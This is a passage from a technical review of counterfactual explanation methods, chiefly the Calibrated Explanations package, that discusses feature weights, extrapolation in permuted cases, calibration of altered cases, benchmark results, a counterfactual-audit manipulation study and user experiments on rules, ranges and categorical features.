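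| Score | Weights of $A_1$, $A_2$, $A_3$ for the decision | Sets that reverse the decision | Score with only $A_1$, only $A_2$ or only $A_3$ off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ and $A_2$ together | 11, 11, 2 |
| $A_1A_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ alone; $A_2$ alone | 0, 0, 1 |
| $(A_1 + A_2)(1 - A_3) - A_1A_2(2 - 3A_3)$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Any one of the three alone | 0, 0, 0 |

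In the bottom row, $A_3$ has a weight of 0 even though switching it off reverses the decision. Its effect is positive in some orders and negative in others, and these effects average to 0.

The same argument applies fully to the feature weight in the 2023 paper, which is also an average and can cancel in the same way. It applies only partly to the newer ranking of rules by impact, which uses each rule's own change. In the top row, $A_3$ would still come first, with an impact of 20 compared with 11 for each of the others, and a reader who looked only at the order would make the mistake that Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe. But each rule also includes the resulting prediction. The last column is different in every row, so the rules distinguish three systems that the weights do not distinguish.

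The single-feature rules don't reveal the pair in the top row. The conjunctive rules should reveal it, because $A_1$ and $A_2$ each have a rule to combine. But if nearly all the calibration cases with scores of 2 or more were positive, the calibrator might map 2, 11 and 22 to the same probability. All three rules would then disappear, and so would the pair.

The user must also know the threshold to read the decision from a rule. In one case study, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used data on 71,938 real loans to simulate a lender that refused anyone whose probability of default was above 23%. One refused applicant could have reversed the decision either by asking for a smaller loan or by having a higher income. If the threshold had been 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes, but the SHAP weights of the two features were 0.5 each at both thresholds.

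Counterfactual rules would show the probability of default after each change, and a user could compare it with 23% or 20.5%. The package's filters would not help because their boundary is fixed at 50%. If a rule lowered an applicant's probability of default from 25% to 20%, the filters would label it super-factual because it strengthens the prediction of "no default", even though it would change the lender's decision from refusal to approval.

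Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not object to using feature weights to describe predictions, which is what SHAP was designed for. Their own search can sort sets by something close to impact, the change in score divided by a cost that the user assigns to the features, but it returns a set only if the set reverses the decision.

### Cases that could not exist

Changing one feature and keeping the rest can produce a case that makes no sense. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. A method that varies pregnancy independently will give the model pregnant men as inputs. The training data contain no such people, so its predictions for them depend on how the model happens to extrapolate.

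Hooker and Mentch studied methods that shuffle a feature's values across a data set and measure how much the predictions worsen. They simulated an outcome that depended on ten features with known coefficients and made two of them, $x_1$ and $x_2$, strongly correlated. Three others had the same coefficient as this pair, so all five should have been equally important. With random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked higher than the other three, and often higher than a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. When all the features were independent, the ranking was correct.

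A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ was correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect. The forest learned this fairly well where there were data, but in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other is low, its predictions also changed with $x_2$. A tree can only predict an average of training cases, and the cases nearest an empty corner may differ from it in either feature. Neural networks also failed in the empty corners, but their predictions there varied widely from one trained network to the next.

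Linear models were not affected. Hooker and Mentch proved that when a linear model predicts a number, changing a feature moves the prediction along a straight line, with the same slope whatever the values of the other features. The problem therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a very common combination.

The result applies to counterfactual rules because Hooker and Mentch also examined plots of how the prediction for a single case changes with one feature. A numerical rule averages three points on such a curve, after calibration. In their simulations, the curves followed the true relationship where there were data but could depart from it elsewhere. They suggested that the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues might have a similar problem, but did not investigate it.

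How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. A rule for "pregnant = yes" correctly describes what the model would return for a pregnant man, which an engineer looking for faults might find useful but a doctor would not. Income and loan size raise a subtler version of the problem. A much higher income with the same small loan is possible but unusual, and the rule doesn't show that the model was trained on few such cases.

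Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that the problem affects every non-trivial measure of this kind, including SHAP. They address it by restricting the new values. They predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained, on a transformed scale that keeps every value within the observed range. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula (a standard model of correlation) describes how the features depend on each other.

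A similar restriction on counterfactual rules would allow only incomes that are plausible for someone with the applicant's other features. Strongly correlated features would then have few alternative values left to try, so they would appear to matter less. Hooker and Mentch found this effect with restricted importance measures, under which the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ fell as the correlation between them increased.

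The choice of alternative values can change the whole explanation. In the simulated lending study, Fernández-Loría and colleagues first replaced features with their averages. One refused applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, and reducing the amount to the average was enough to reverse the decision. They then replaced each feature with the value expected for an otherwise similar approved applicant. The loan was only $123 above that expected value, and the single remaining explanation was that the applicant's income was $32,568 below its expected value.

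### Guarded rules

The package now has an optional "guarded" mode that removes implausible rules. According to Calibrated Explanations' *Guarded explanations*, it tests altered copies of the case before it accepts a rule:

1. For a categorical feature, it tests each alternative category directly.
2. For a numerical feature, it tests each bin at one or two representative values. It uses the median if the bin contains few calibration cases, and the 10th and 90th percentiles if it contains many.
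3. It compares each altered copy with its nearest neighbours among real cases, and rejects the category or bin if the copy is too unusual. The default confidence level is 0.9.

The user can then request an audit that counts the candidates the guard accepted and rejected. The audit is useful because a rule may now be missing for a reason unrelated to its effect.

For the incomes above 40 in the loan example (42, 46, 50, 58, 70 and 120), the guard would test either 54 alone or both 44 and 95. It would not test 120. The documentation therefore warns that the guard does not certify every point in an interval it accepts.

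The error rate is not guaranteed for whole intervals either. A confidence level of 0.9 gives a nominal false positive rate of 10% for the single points that the guard tests. According to the documentation, the rate for intervals can be higher, especially for wide bins near the edge of the data. Testing two points per bin would also increase the rate. If each point has a 10% chance of failing by mistake, and the guard rejects a bin when either point fails, the chance of wrongly rejecting the bin can be as high as 20%.

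The guard also doesn't check whether the original case is unusual. Suppose a typing error gives the applicant an income of 9,000 (nine million). Every income probe replaces this with an ordinary value, so the probes look plausible, but the base prediction the user compares them with is meaningless. The package has a separate function for checking the original case. Calibrated Explanations' *Guarded explanations quickstart* also warns that the guard provides no guarantees if the population changes after calibration.

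By default, the guard doesn't rescale features before measuring distance, and the documentation should give this more attention. If income is in dollars and pregnancy is 0 or 1, a $200 difference in income counts 200 times as much as the difference between pregnant and not pregnant. A pregnant man would be very close to other men with similar incomes, so the guard would probably accept him. Anyone who uses guarded rules on features with different units should turn rescaling on.

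### Calibration for altered cases

The calibrator learns from real cases but is then applied to scores for probes, which are cases the program has made up. The Calibrated Explanations documentation states that calibration assumes new cases resemble the calibration set, and a probe can break this assumption even if the original case satisfies it.

Suppose the model gives the loan applicant, altered to be a home owner, a score of 0.3. The calibrator looks up how often real applicants with scores near 0.3 were refused. Those people might mostly be older, with long credit histories, whereas the altered applicant is 23 and has hardly any. Because the calibrator uses only the score, it gives the altered applicant the older group's probability. The user can't detect this mismatch from the interval, since its width depends on the calibration cases around that score and not on how unusual the altered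 applicant is.

Other methods have the same difficulty. *CONFEX* (2025) combines a search for counterfactuals with conformal prediction, which also relies on new cases being like the calibration set. A simple version of the method found a counterfactual in a region with no data nearby, where the usual guarantee doesn't hold. A guarantee for each individual case would solve this, but no method can provide an exact one from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution, unless the features are discrete.

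Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, tried to quantify the damage. They consider explanations, such as those of SHAP and LIME, that combine a model's predictions for many altered copies of a case. Let $\phi$ be the list of contributions for the $d$ features, and let $\phi^*$ be the list that the same method would produce if the model were perfectly calibrated on all the altered copies. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

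$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 \le 2\,CE_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

The left side is the average squared error of the contributions. $CE_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error across the kinds of alteration. Decker and colleagues conclude that calibrating a model on unaltered cases is not enough, because the bound depends on its calibration on altered ones.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the bound is too loose to support it with a useful number. For Shapley values based on probabilities, each contribution lies between −1 and 1, so the left side is at most 4. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the square root alone is 4.9, so the theorem allows any explanation, even if the calibration error is zero. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a badly calibrated model must produce a bad explanation.

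Their measurements are more persuasive. They blanked out parts of photographs and found that the calibration errors of three image classifiers tended to grow as they removed more pixels. They then recalibrated the models on partly blanked images, with a separate correction for each of ten levels of blanking. This reduced the largest error by 85% to 96%. The resulting explanations also agreed somewhat better with the regions people consider important. For one model's Shapley values, the correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240.

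Blanking out half a photograph is far more drastic than changing one applicant's housing, so we can infer little from these figures about how large the error is for counterfactual rules. The probability given in a categorical rule is the calibrated probability of a single altered case, so any miscalibration for that case appears directly in the rule.

Users also can't simply recalibrate on altered records the way Decker and colleagues did on altered photographs. Those researchers knew the correct labels, because a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog when half of it is missing. When a program changes a tenant into a home owner, the correct label may change too, and nobody has observed it.

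## What tests on data sets show

Researchers can test an explanation method without human participants by running it on public data sets and measuring the output. For Calibrated Explanations, they have measured how much the explanations vary between runs, how many rules the method produces and how long it takes. For other counterfactual methods, they have also measured how realistic the altered cases are and whether a different model gives those cases the same class.

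### How much explanations vary between runs

Löfström and colleagues ran two experiments for the 2023 paper, using 25 public two-class data sets. They trained random forests and XGBoost models (another kind of tree ensemble) and explained 20 test cases from each data set, repeating each explanation 30 times.

In the first experiment, only the random seed changed between runs. In the second, each run used newly drawn training and calibration sets and a newly trained model. Both experiments measured the variance of the weight of the most influential feature, defined as the one that most often had the largest weight.

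| Average variance over 30 runs | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weight, same model and calibration set | $7.6 \times 10^{-34}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{-33}$ |
| Feature weight, new model and calibration set | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| The model's own uncalibrated probability, new model | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The first row is practically zero, with differences of less than $10^{-16}$, about the size of rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. The definition implies this result because the procedure involves no random sampling, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as described. Repeatability is an advantage over LIME, but a weak one on its own, since a program that gave every feature a weight of zero would also be repeatable.

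The second row is more informative. Löfström and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly robust, because the weights vary about as much as the model's probabilities. But feature weights are usually much smaller than probabilities, so the same variance is larger relative to them. A variance of 0.015 is a standard deviation of 0.12, which is more than the largest weight for the diabetes patient in the same paper (0.11, for glucose) and well above the next two (about 0.07).

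On the diabetes data, the standard deviation was 0.13 with XGBoost and 0.12 with random forests. If this patient's weights vary as much as those of the test cases, training on a new sample from the same population could easily remove or reverse the effect of glucose.

The figures for the model's own probability are also oddly uniform. After the first three data sets in the published table, they stay between 0.014 and 0.018, while the variance of the weights ranges from 0.003 to 0.030. A running average would produce this pattern. If the column contains running averages, the overall figure of 0.016 is still about right, but comparisons for individual data sets mean little.

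### What the 2023 experiments left out

The published results have separate columns for factual and counterfactual explanations, but the columns are identical for every data set. They should differ wherever the most influential feature is numerical, because the two kinds of explanation use different discretizers and so average over different alternative values. Most likely, the experiment recorded the same weights twice.

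Feature weights differ from counterfactual rules, and the experiments did not separately test the probabilities in the rules or the order of the rules. A more direct test would count how often the same rule came first in the 30 runs, and how often a rule that changed the class in one run did so in the others. The experiments also did not test whether the probabilities are calibrated for altered cases. Decker and colleagues consider this calibration essential for reliable explanations.

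*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, less favourable comparison on 31 regression data sets. Every outcome was scaled between 0 and 1, and the model was again retrained for each run. The median variance of the top feature's weight was 0.0029 for Calibrated Explanations, compared with 0.00056 for LIME and 0.00011 for SHAP. The models' predictions had an average variance of only 0.00017. Some of the gap may arise because the methods define their weights differently, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that Calibrated Explanations is robust.

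The same comparison found an exception to the rule that the same inputs always give the same explanation. Even with the model and calibration set fixed, explanations of the probability that a number is below a threshold had an average variance of 0.0048, a standard deviation of about 0.07. According to the paper, this happens because a small change in a predicted number can cause a much larger change in the probability, especially near the threshold. Users of this option can fix the random seed, or run the explanation several times to see how much it changes.

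### How many rules change the class

In their 2024 paper, Löfström and colleagues counted the rules the method produced in each category. Their classification example was the Wine data set, which has 4,898 wines and 11 features. They trained random forests and used calibration sets of 100 or 500 cases. The table gives the average number of rules per wine, and its last column combines the "potential" rules, whose intervals include 0.5.

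| Calibration cases | Rules allowed | Total | Clearly change the class | Weaken the prediction | Strengthen the prediction | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Single-feature | 13.03 | 1.17 | 8.40 | 2.90 | 0.56 |
| 500 | Single-feature | 15.23 | 1.98 | 9.47 | 3.52 | 0.26 |
| 100 | Conjunctive as well | 33.84 | 6.05 | 18.72 | 6.32 | 2.17 |
| 500 | Conjunctive as well | 39.00 | 8.94 | 21.40 | 7.05 | 1.22 |

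With 100 calibration cases, only 9% of the single-feature rules clearly changed the class, and with 500, 13% did. Nearly two thirds weakened the prediction without changing the class. Most of the "counterfactuals" therefore did not clearly change the decision, but the filter for counter-factual rules would select those that did.

Although the average was 1.17 such rules per wine, a wine near the decision boundary may have several, and one that the model classifies confidently may have none. The averages don't show how many wines had none, which is what someone who wants a different decision would most like to know.

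With the larger calibration set, the number of rules that clearly changed the class rose by 0.81 per wine, while the number of potential rules fell by only 0.30. So most of the increase can't have come from potential rules that became more certain. This fits the earlier point that small calibration sets have wide steps, which can hide or shrink a change in the model's score.

With the smaller calibration set, allowing conjunctive rules added about 21 rules per wine, and 23% of these clearly changed the class. This is much better than 9%, but it probably overstates the number of new options, because many conjunctive rules repeat the effect of one strong condition.

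The lists were longer for the paper's other data set, the California house prices. With 100 calibration cases, each house had an average of 26.45 single-feature rules, of which 1.03 clearly changed the class. With 500 calibration cases and conjunctive rules, a user would have had to look through about 74 rules to find the 12 that clearly changed the class. More calibration data also helped, as the number of potential single-feature rules fell from 4.33 to 0.80 when the calibration set grew from 100 to 500 cases.

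### Faster explanations, but no rules

The 2023 paper describes Calibrated Explanations as fast but doesn't tabulate running times. Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues later measured them on the same 25 data sets. Explaining a case took 0.220 seconds on average, ranging from 0.004 seconds for a data set with four features to 1.336 seconds for one with 38. Their new method, Fast Calibrated Explanations, took 0.002 seconds.

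The fast version is about 100 times faster than the ordinary method on average, but a few slow data sets dominate this figure. Based on medians, the speedup is about 30 times. On the regression data, even the ordinary method was faster than LIME and SHAP, taking 0.023 seconds per case compared with 0.093 and 0.249 respectively.

The fast version saves time by doing the alterations in advance:

1. Make several copies of the calibration set.
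2. For each feature, shuffle its values in the copies or add random noise to them, and fit a separate calibrator to the resulting scores.
3. To explain a case, compute its score once and look it up in the ordinary calibrator and in each feature's calibrator.
4. Subtract each feature's result from the ordinary one to get that feature's weight.

The preparation takes about 25 times as long as for the ordinary method, but this is still only about a thousandth of a second.

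The fast version gives only feature weights, with no conditions attached, and can't produce counterfactual rules or conjunctions. The paper calls this a small loss of detail, which may be fair for someone who only wants to know which features matter. But the fast version can't be used to find out what would happen if, for example, housing were owned.

The accuracy of the weights is unclear because the published comparison doesn't measure how closely they match those of the ordinary method. The algorithm may also have a more serious problem, because the only thing it uses about a case is its score. A tenant and a home owner with the same score would therefore get the same weight for housing. The paper notes a related problem for ordinary regression, where the weights have the same proportions for every case.

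### Manipulated models

Tests of other counterfactual methods have found problems that a repeatability test can't detect. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest model owner can make an unfair model pass an audit.

An auditor can check whether men and women who are refused loans need equally large changes to get approved by running a nearest-point search for each person and comparing the average distances. But the model's owner can train a neural network so that the search gets stuck at a distant counterfactual for both groups, which makes the model look fair. After a small, fixed change to a person's data, the same search finds a much closer counterfactual, and the owner can secretly apply this change to men only. In one example, it changed the applicant's age by half a year.

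Slack and colleagues tested this manipulation on four search methods, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, with one data set on credit and one on crime. The secret change reduced the favoured group's distance by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1. In the most extreme case, an auditor would have seen average distances of 35.7 and 35.3 for the two groups, while the favoured group's real distance was 1.8. The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than an honest one, so an auditor would not have detected the manipulation from their accuracy.

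Starting the search from a randomly shifted point was the most effective defence. It cut the advantage in the extreme case from a factor of 20.1 to 1.2, although the manipulated model was also less accurate (75.3% compared with 80.9%).

This attack works because the search moves step by step and can get stuck. Calibrated Explanations tries a fixed list of values, so it can't get stuck this way, and neither can an exact search. But Calibrated Explanations might be open to a different attack. An owner who has the calibration set can work out most of the values it will try, and could train the model to behave well at them. Slack and colleagues tested only neural networks and step-by-step searches, so their results don't show how difficult this would be.

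### Counterfactuals without support in the data

A model can also mislead users without anyone intending it. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) looked for small pockets in which a model predicts a class even though they contain no correctly classified training case of that class. They call a counterfactual "unjustified" if it lies in such a pocket, and "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without leaving that class.

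They looked for these pockets by sampling many points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class. They grouped the sampled points of that class into clusters and checked whether each cluster connected to a training case. Between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified pocket nearby. The highest figure was for criminal recidivism data, where on average 27% of the nearby points of the other class were unjustified.

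These figures show that such pockets are common, but they don't measure how often explanation methods end up in them. Laugel and colleagues therefore tested three methods on the riskiest cases, for which more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactual points were unjustified. On the recidivism data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals were still justified. The lowest figure, 63%, came from the small Iris data set. LORE, modified to return cases instead of rules, did at least as well as the other two methods on every data set. Laugel and colleagues suggest that methods do better when they aren't restricted to the closest possible counterfactual.

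A probe in Calibrated Explanations could also land in such a pocket. A numerical rule would dilute the probe's effect by averaging it with those of two other probes, but a categorical rule would report it in full. The package's guarded mode would catch only some of these probes, because it tests whether a probe is close to real cases, not whether the model's prediction there has any support.

### When equally good models disagree

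Several models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and the set of good models the Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan that one model refuses and an equally accurate one would approve. Counterfactuals have the same weakness, because a change that reverses one model's decision may not reverse another's.

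Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, measured how often seven kinds of classifier gave counterfactuals the wanted class. They trained the classifiers, including a random forest, XGBoost and neural networks, on each data set and generated the counterfactuals with four existing methods and their own, DensityFlow.

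| Data set | Average accuracy of the seven models | Agreement with the wanted class, four existing methods | Agreement with the wanted class, DensityFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 86% | 66–75% | 90% |
| Compas (recidivism) | 68% | 39–61% | 73% |
| HELOC (home credit) | 71% | 44–77% | 76% |
| Blood (donation) | 80% | 29–51% | 66% |

Tan and colleagues chose the four existing methods because they were designed for robustness, so the results are worrying. Even with the best method for each data set, between 10% and 34% of the individual verdicts went the wrong way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the existing methods, though. Two of them need access to a model's internals, so Tan and colleagues gave them a single neural network but judged the results on all seven models. A third was designed for mild changes to one model, not for a switch to a different kind of model.

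DensityFlow steers counterfactuals towards regions with many real cases of the desired class. Without this feature, its agreement fell from 90% to 82% on the Adult data and from 66% to 50% on the Blood data. On the Adult data, the seven models also disagreed more where there were fewer real cases. This is consistent with Hooker and Mentch's finding that flexible models behave erratically in regions with little or no data. But Tan and colleagues warn that some people are unusual, and a method that avoids sparse regions may serve them badly.

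The second experiment in the 2023 paper was a milder version of this test, since each run produced a new model of the same kind. Switching to a different kind of model could change the rules more. A rule's probability interval doesn't account for such a switch, because it describes one model's calibrated probability. If the bank replaced its random forest with an equally accurate neural network, the probability for "housing = owns" could move well outside the interval $[0.30, 0.34]$.

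Researchers are still working on how to provide recourse (something a person can do to get a different decision) when good models disagree. *ElliCE* (2026) aims for recourse that provably holds across a Rashomon set, a set of models that perform about equally well. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) addresses the same problem.

### Recent benchmarks

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because they use different data, models and measures. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to make methods comparable by running 14 counterfactual methods on 18 data sets under the same conditions. They measured how often each method reached the desired output, how far it moved the case from its original values, how many features it changed, and how well the result fitted the distribution of real cases.

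No method was best at everything. Among the methods that explain single cases, CCHVAE and PPCEF, which use generative models, almost always reached the wanted class and produced realistic cases. The method of Wachter and colleagues stayed closer to the original case, but its counterfactuals could fall where real cases are rare. DiCE was one of the two methods that changed the fewest features. T-CREx, which explains groups, gave close and realistic counterfactuals when it succeeded, but its success rate was very low.

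*HyConEx* (2025) illustrates the conflict between closeness and realism. On a simple artificial data set, Wachter's method reached the desired class 99% of the time, but none of its counterfactuals counted as plausible. All of PPCEF's counterfactuals counted as plausible, but they were about 70% further from the original cases than Wachter's.

PPCEF's high score for realism in CEL deserves some caution. Two of CEL's authors helped create PPCEF. PPCEF generates its counterfactuals with a normalizing flow, a type of density model, and CEL also uses a normalizing flow to score how realistic counterfactuals are. A method tends to do well on a measure so similar to its own objective.

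CEL doesn't include Calibrated Explanations, and its measures wouldn't suit the method. In CEL's classification tests, a counterfactual succeeds only if the model assigns it the desired class. By that standard, only about one in eight of the single-feature rules for the Wine data would succeed, counting the potential rules that probably change the class. The rest would count as failures, even though the method includes them on purpose. CEL's comparison used neural networks and linear and logistic regression, whereas the 2023 evaluation of Calibrated Explanations used only tree ensembles.

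Furman and colleagues leave tests of robustness and fairness to future work, so the benchmark doesn't show which methods' counterfactuals would stay valid if the model changed. None of its measures involves people, although a counterfactual can be close, realistic and correct about the model and still give its reader a false idea of how the model works.

Such scores are a poor measure of usefulness, as LORE illustrates. It did well in the test by Laugel and colleagues, but the experts interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* (2025) disagreed about its explanations. One called them "hardly helpful" and another "fairly intelligible". They agreed that the format was unclear, especially about what would happen if other circumstances changed too. The 2023 paper on Calibrated Explanations left evaluation with users to future work, so its experiments can't show whether anyone understands a model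 better after reading the rules.

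## What experiments with people show

Experiments with people use objective and subjective measures. Objective measures record what participants can do after seeing an explanation, such as predict the model's output for a new case, spot its errors or make a good decision. Subjective measures are participants' own ratings, for example of their satisfaction or their trust in the system, and aren't enough on their own to show whether participants learned anything.

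Few experiments have tested counterfactual explanations with people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which only 21% included any test with users and about 7% tested specific properties of the method they proposed. No published experiment appears to have tested Calibrated Explanations with users, so the evidence has to come from experiments on explanations that resemble its rules in some respects.

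### Categorical and numerical features

The experiment by Warren and colleagues used explanations very similar to single-feature rules. They recruited 127 paid participants through the website Prolific to try a simulated app called SafeLimit. The app predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used three numerical features (units of alcohol, body weight and duration of drinking) and two categorical ones (gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty).

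In a training phase, participants predicted the app's verdict on 40 people. After each answer they saw the correct verdict, in a form that depended on their group. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group would read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the verdict on 40 new people, with no feedback or explanations.

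| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy slightly. The counterfactual group got three or four more answers right out of 80 than the control group, and guessing between "over" and "under" would have got about half right. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from either of the other groups'. The paper reports a gap of 0.22 standard deviations between the counterfactual and control groups, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.58, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

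Compared with people given causal explanations, those given counterfactual ones rated themselves clearly more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the app more, even though both kinds helped people's predictions about equally. Neither group's ratings differed significantly from those of the control group, which received no explanation.

Participants made more accurate predictions when they had to consider gender than any numerical feature. Accuracy also rose between the two phases for gender and stomach fullness, by 0.50 and 0.39 standard deviations, but not for the numerical features. Warren and colleagues conclude that people understand explanations about categorical features more readily, but their data support only the narrower claim that people learn more easily how categorical features affect the verdict, with or without an explanation of those effects. The advantage for categorical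 features did not differ significantly between the groups, and the control group never read an explanation that mentioned a feature.

The number of values a feature takes may matter more than its type. In the experiment, duration took 60 values, weight took 36, and the categorical features took two each. Accuracy in the second phase fell as the number of values rose. If the number of values is the reason, cutting income into "below 28" and "above 40" might make a model easier to learn, because people would have less to remember. Treating a count with few values as categorical might help for the same reason.

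Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) examined the question further in *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems*, and an extended version followed in 2024. Warren's later experiments, with 136 and 211 participants, again found an advantage for categorical features.

The 2022 experiment lasted about 28 minutes, so it doesn't show what people would remember a week later. Warren and colleagues also chose only cases in which changing one feature reversed the verdict. Many rules from Calibrated Explanations don't reverse the verdict, and the experiment doesn't show how people read a rule that changes a probability from 0.60 to 0.55, or one that comes with an interval.

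### Single values and ranges

A numerical rule such as "income > 40" gives a range, whereas most other methods give a single value. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared ranges with single values in a study of 252 participants in the United States. They trained a random forest on loan data with four numerical features and showed each participant explanations for 12 refused applications.

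One group saw single values, for example an income of $854. The other saw ranges, for example an income between $412 and $1,013. Within each group, some participants saw the explanation as a table, some as a sentence and some as a chart. They answered four questions of each of three kinds:

- Which of three changes is most likely to get this application approved?
- Will the model approve this new application?
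- Which feature of an approved application, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to lead to a refusal?

| Measure | Single values | Ranges | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.47 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.20 |
| "Very likely" chosen over "somewhat likely" (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.15 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for, after excluding variation due to the other factors. A value of 0.47 is very large. In the alcohol experiment, the effect of explanation type on accuracy had a value of only 0.08.

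The choice of table, sentence or chart made no clear difference to understanding, but people who saw charts answered the questions faster than people who read sentences, taking 6.0 minutes on average compared with 8.2.

Some of the advantage of ranges comes from the test itself, because people who see a range can check which feature is closest to its limit, and a single value doesn't contain this information. People could also consult the explanation while answering, so the questions measured what they could read off it more than what they had learned about the model. This is still reasonable to measure, since someone deciding what to do about a refused loan would probably have the explanation in front of them too.

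Participants' descriptions of how they judged applications help explain the result. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 judged an application by how close it was to the suggested one, which is unreliable because a nearby application may still be on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Of the 127 who saw ranges, 59 checked whether each value fell inside its range.

Checking the range was the right approach in this experiment because VanNostrand and colleagues used FACET, a method which guarantees that the model will approve any application that falls within all the ranges. A rule such as "income > 40" has no such guarantee, because it averages three probes. If people read it the way they read FACET's ranges, they will assume it holds for every income above 40. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can use ranges, but it also suggests that they would misread ranges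 like this one.

In this study, people who saw ranges understood more and also rated their understanding higher. VanNostrand and colleagues found that self-rated understanding and confidence together predicted 24% of the variation in scores. But the analysis appears to pool the two groups, and ranges raised scores, self-ratings and confidence alike. Some of the association may therefore only reflect the difference between the groups, which makes it weaker evidence that individuals can judge their own understanding.

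In their comments, 69 of the 252 participants were also confused about why the model required the suggested values, especially when a suggestion seemed backwards, such as a larger loan. A few suspected that the lender was "predatory". A counterfactual rule can cause this reaction even when it is correct about the model, because it gives the model's output under a condition without justifying that output.

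### Rules, examples and weights

Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples in a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Both kinds of explanation contrasted the app's advice with an alternative. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the results, rules were better than examples at helping people identify the feature that decided the advice. People who saw rules also reported a better understanding of the app than people who saw no explanation did.

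However, neither rules nor examples made people better at predicting the app's advice, and participants tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. A person who knows that blood sugar was decisive in one case can't tell from that how much insulin the app will recommend in the next. The second finding is more worrying, since people are often supposed to use explanations to catch a model's mistakes.

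Rules may also be harder to remember than weights. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants predicted a model's output with and without the explanation on screen. On a mushroom data set, those who could see rules were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who could see feature weights. But on both this data set and a second one about wine quality, the rules group did significantly worse once the rules were gone, while the weights group did about equally well either way. On the wine data, the weights group was more accurate than the rules group when no explanation was visible.

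This result fits the idea that rules work best for features with few values, since the mushroom data consist of categories and the wine data of measurements. But the two data sets also differ in other ways, and two are not enough to settle the question. For Calibrated Explanations, which can produce both formats, the result suggests showing counterfactual rules to someone working on a particular case and factual weights to someone who wants to learn how the model behaves.

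Ratings can also depend on the task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people trusted rule-based explanations more than example-based ones when they had a decision to make. In proxy tasks, which ask people to predict the AI's output, they trusted example-based explanations more. Both kinds of explanation improved people's performance when they worked with the AI, with no significant difference between them. The alcohol experiment was a proxy task, so its ratings of satisfaction and trust might not apply to people making real decisions.

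### Familiar subjects and wrong decisions

People already know something about alcohol and driving, which makes it hard to tell what an explanation has added. To deal with this, Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, showed half the participants the original SafeLimit app and the other half a disguised version called "ChemSafe", which judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. ChemSafe's cases had the same values and logic but different feature names. For example, weight became "occupational exposure limit" and units of alcohol became pH.

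In each of four experiments, participants rated how helpful they found the explanations for 16 cases and then answered questions about 16 new cases. The explanations mentioned one feature and a direction of change, such as "if she had drunk fewer units", but no exact number.

In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They were right 66% of the time for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones for both apps, but made equally accurate predictions with either. Warren and colleagues found the same mismatch between ratings and performance, but this experiment adapted its cases and app from theirs, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation.

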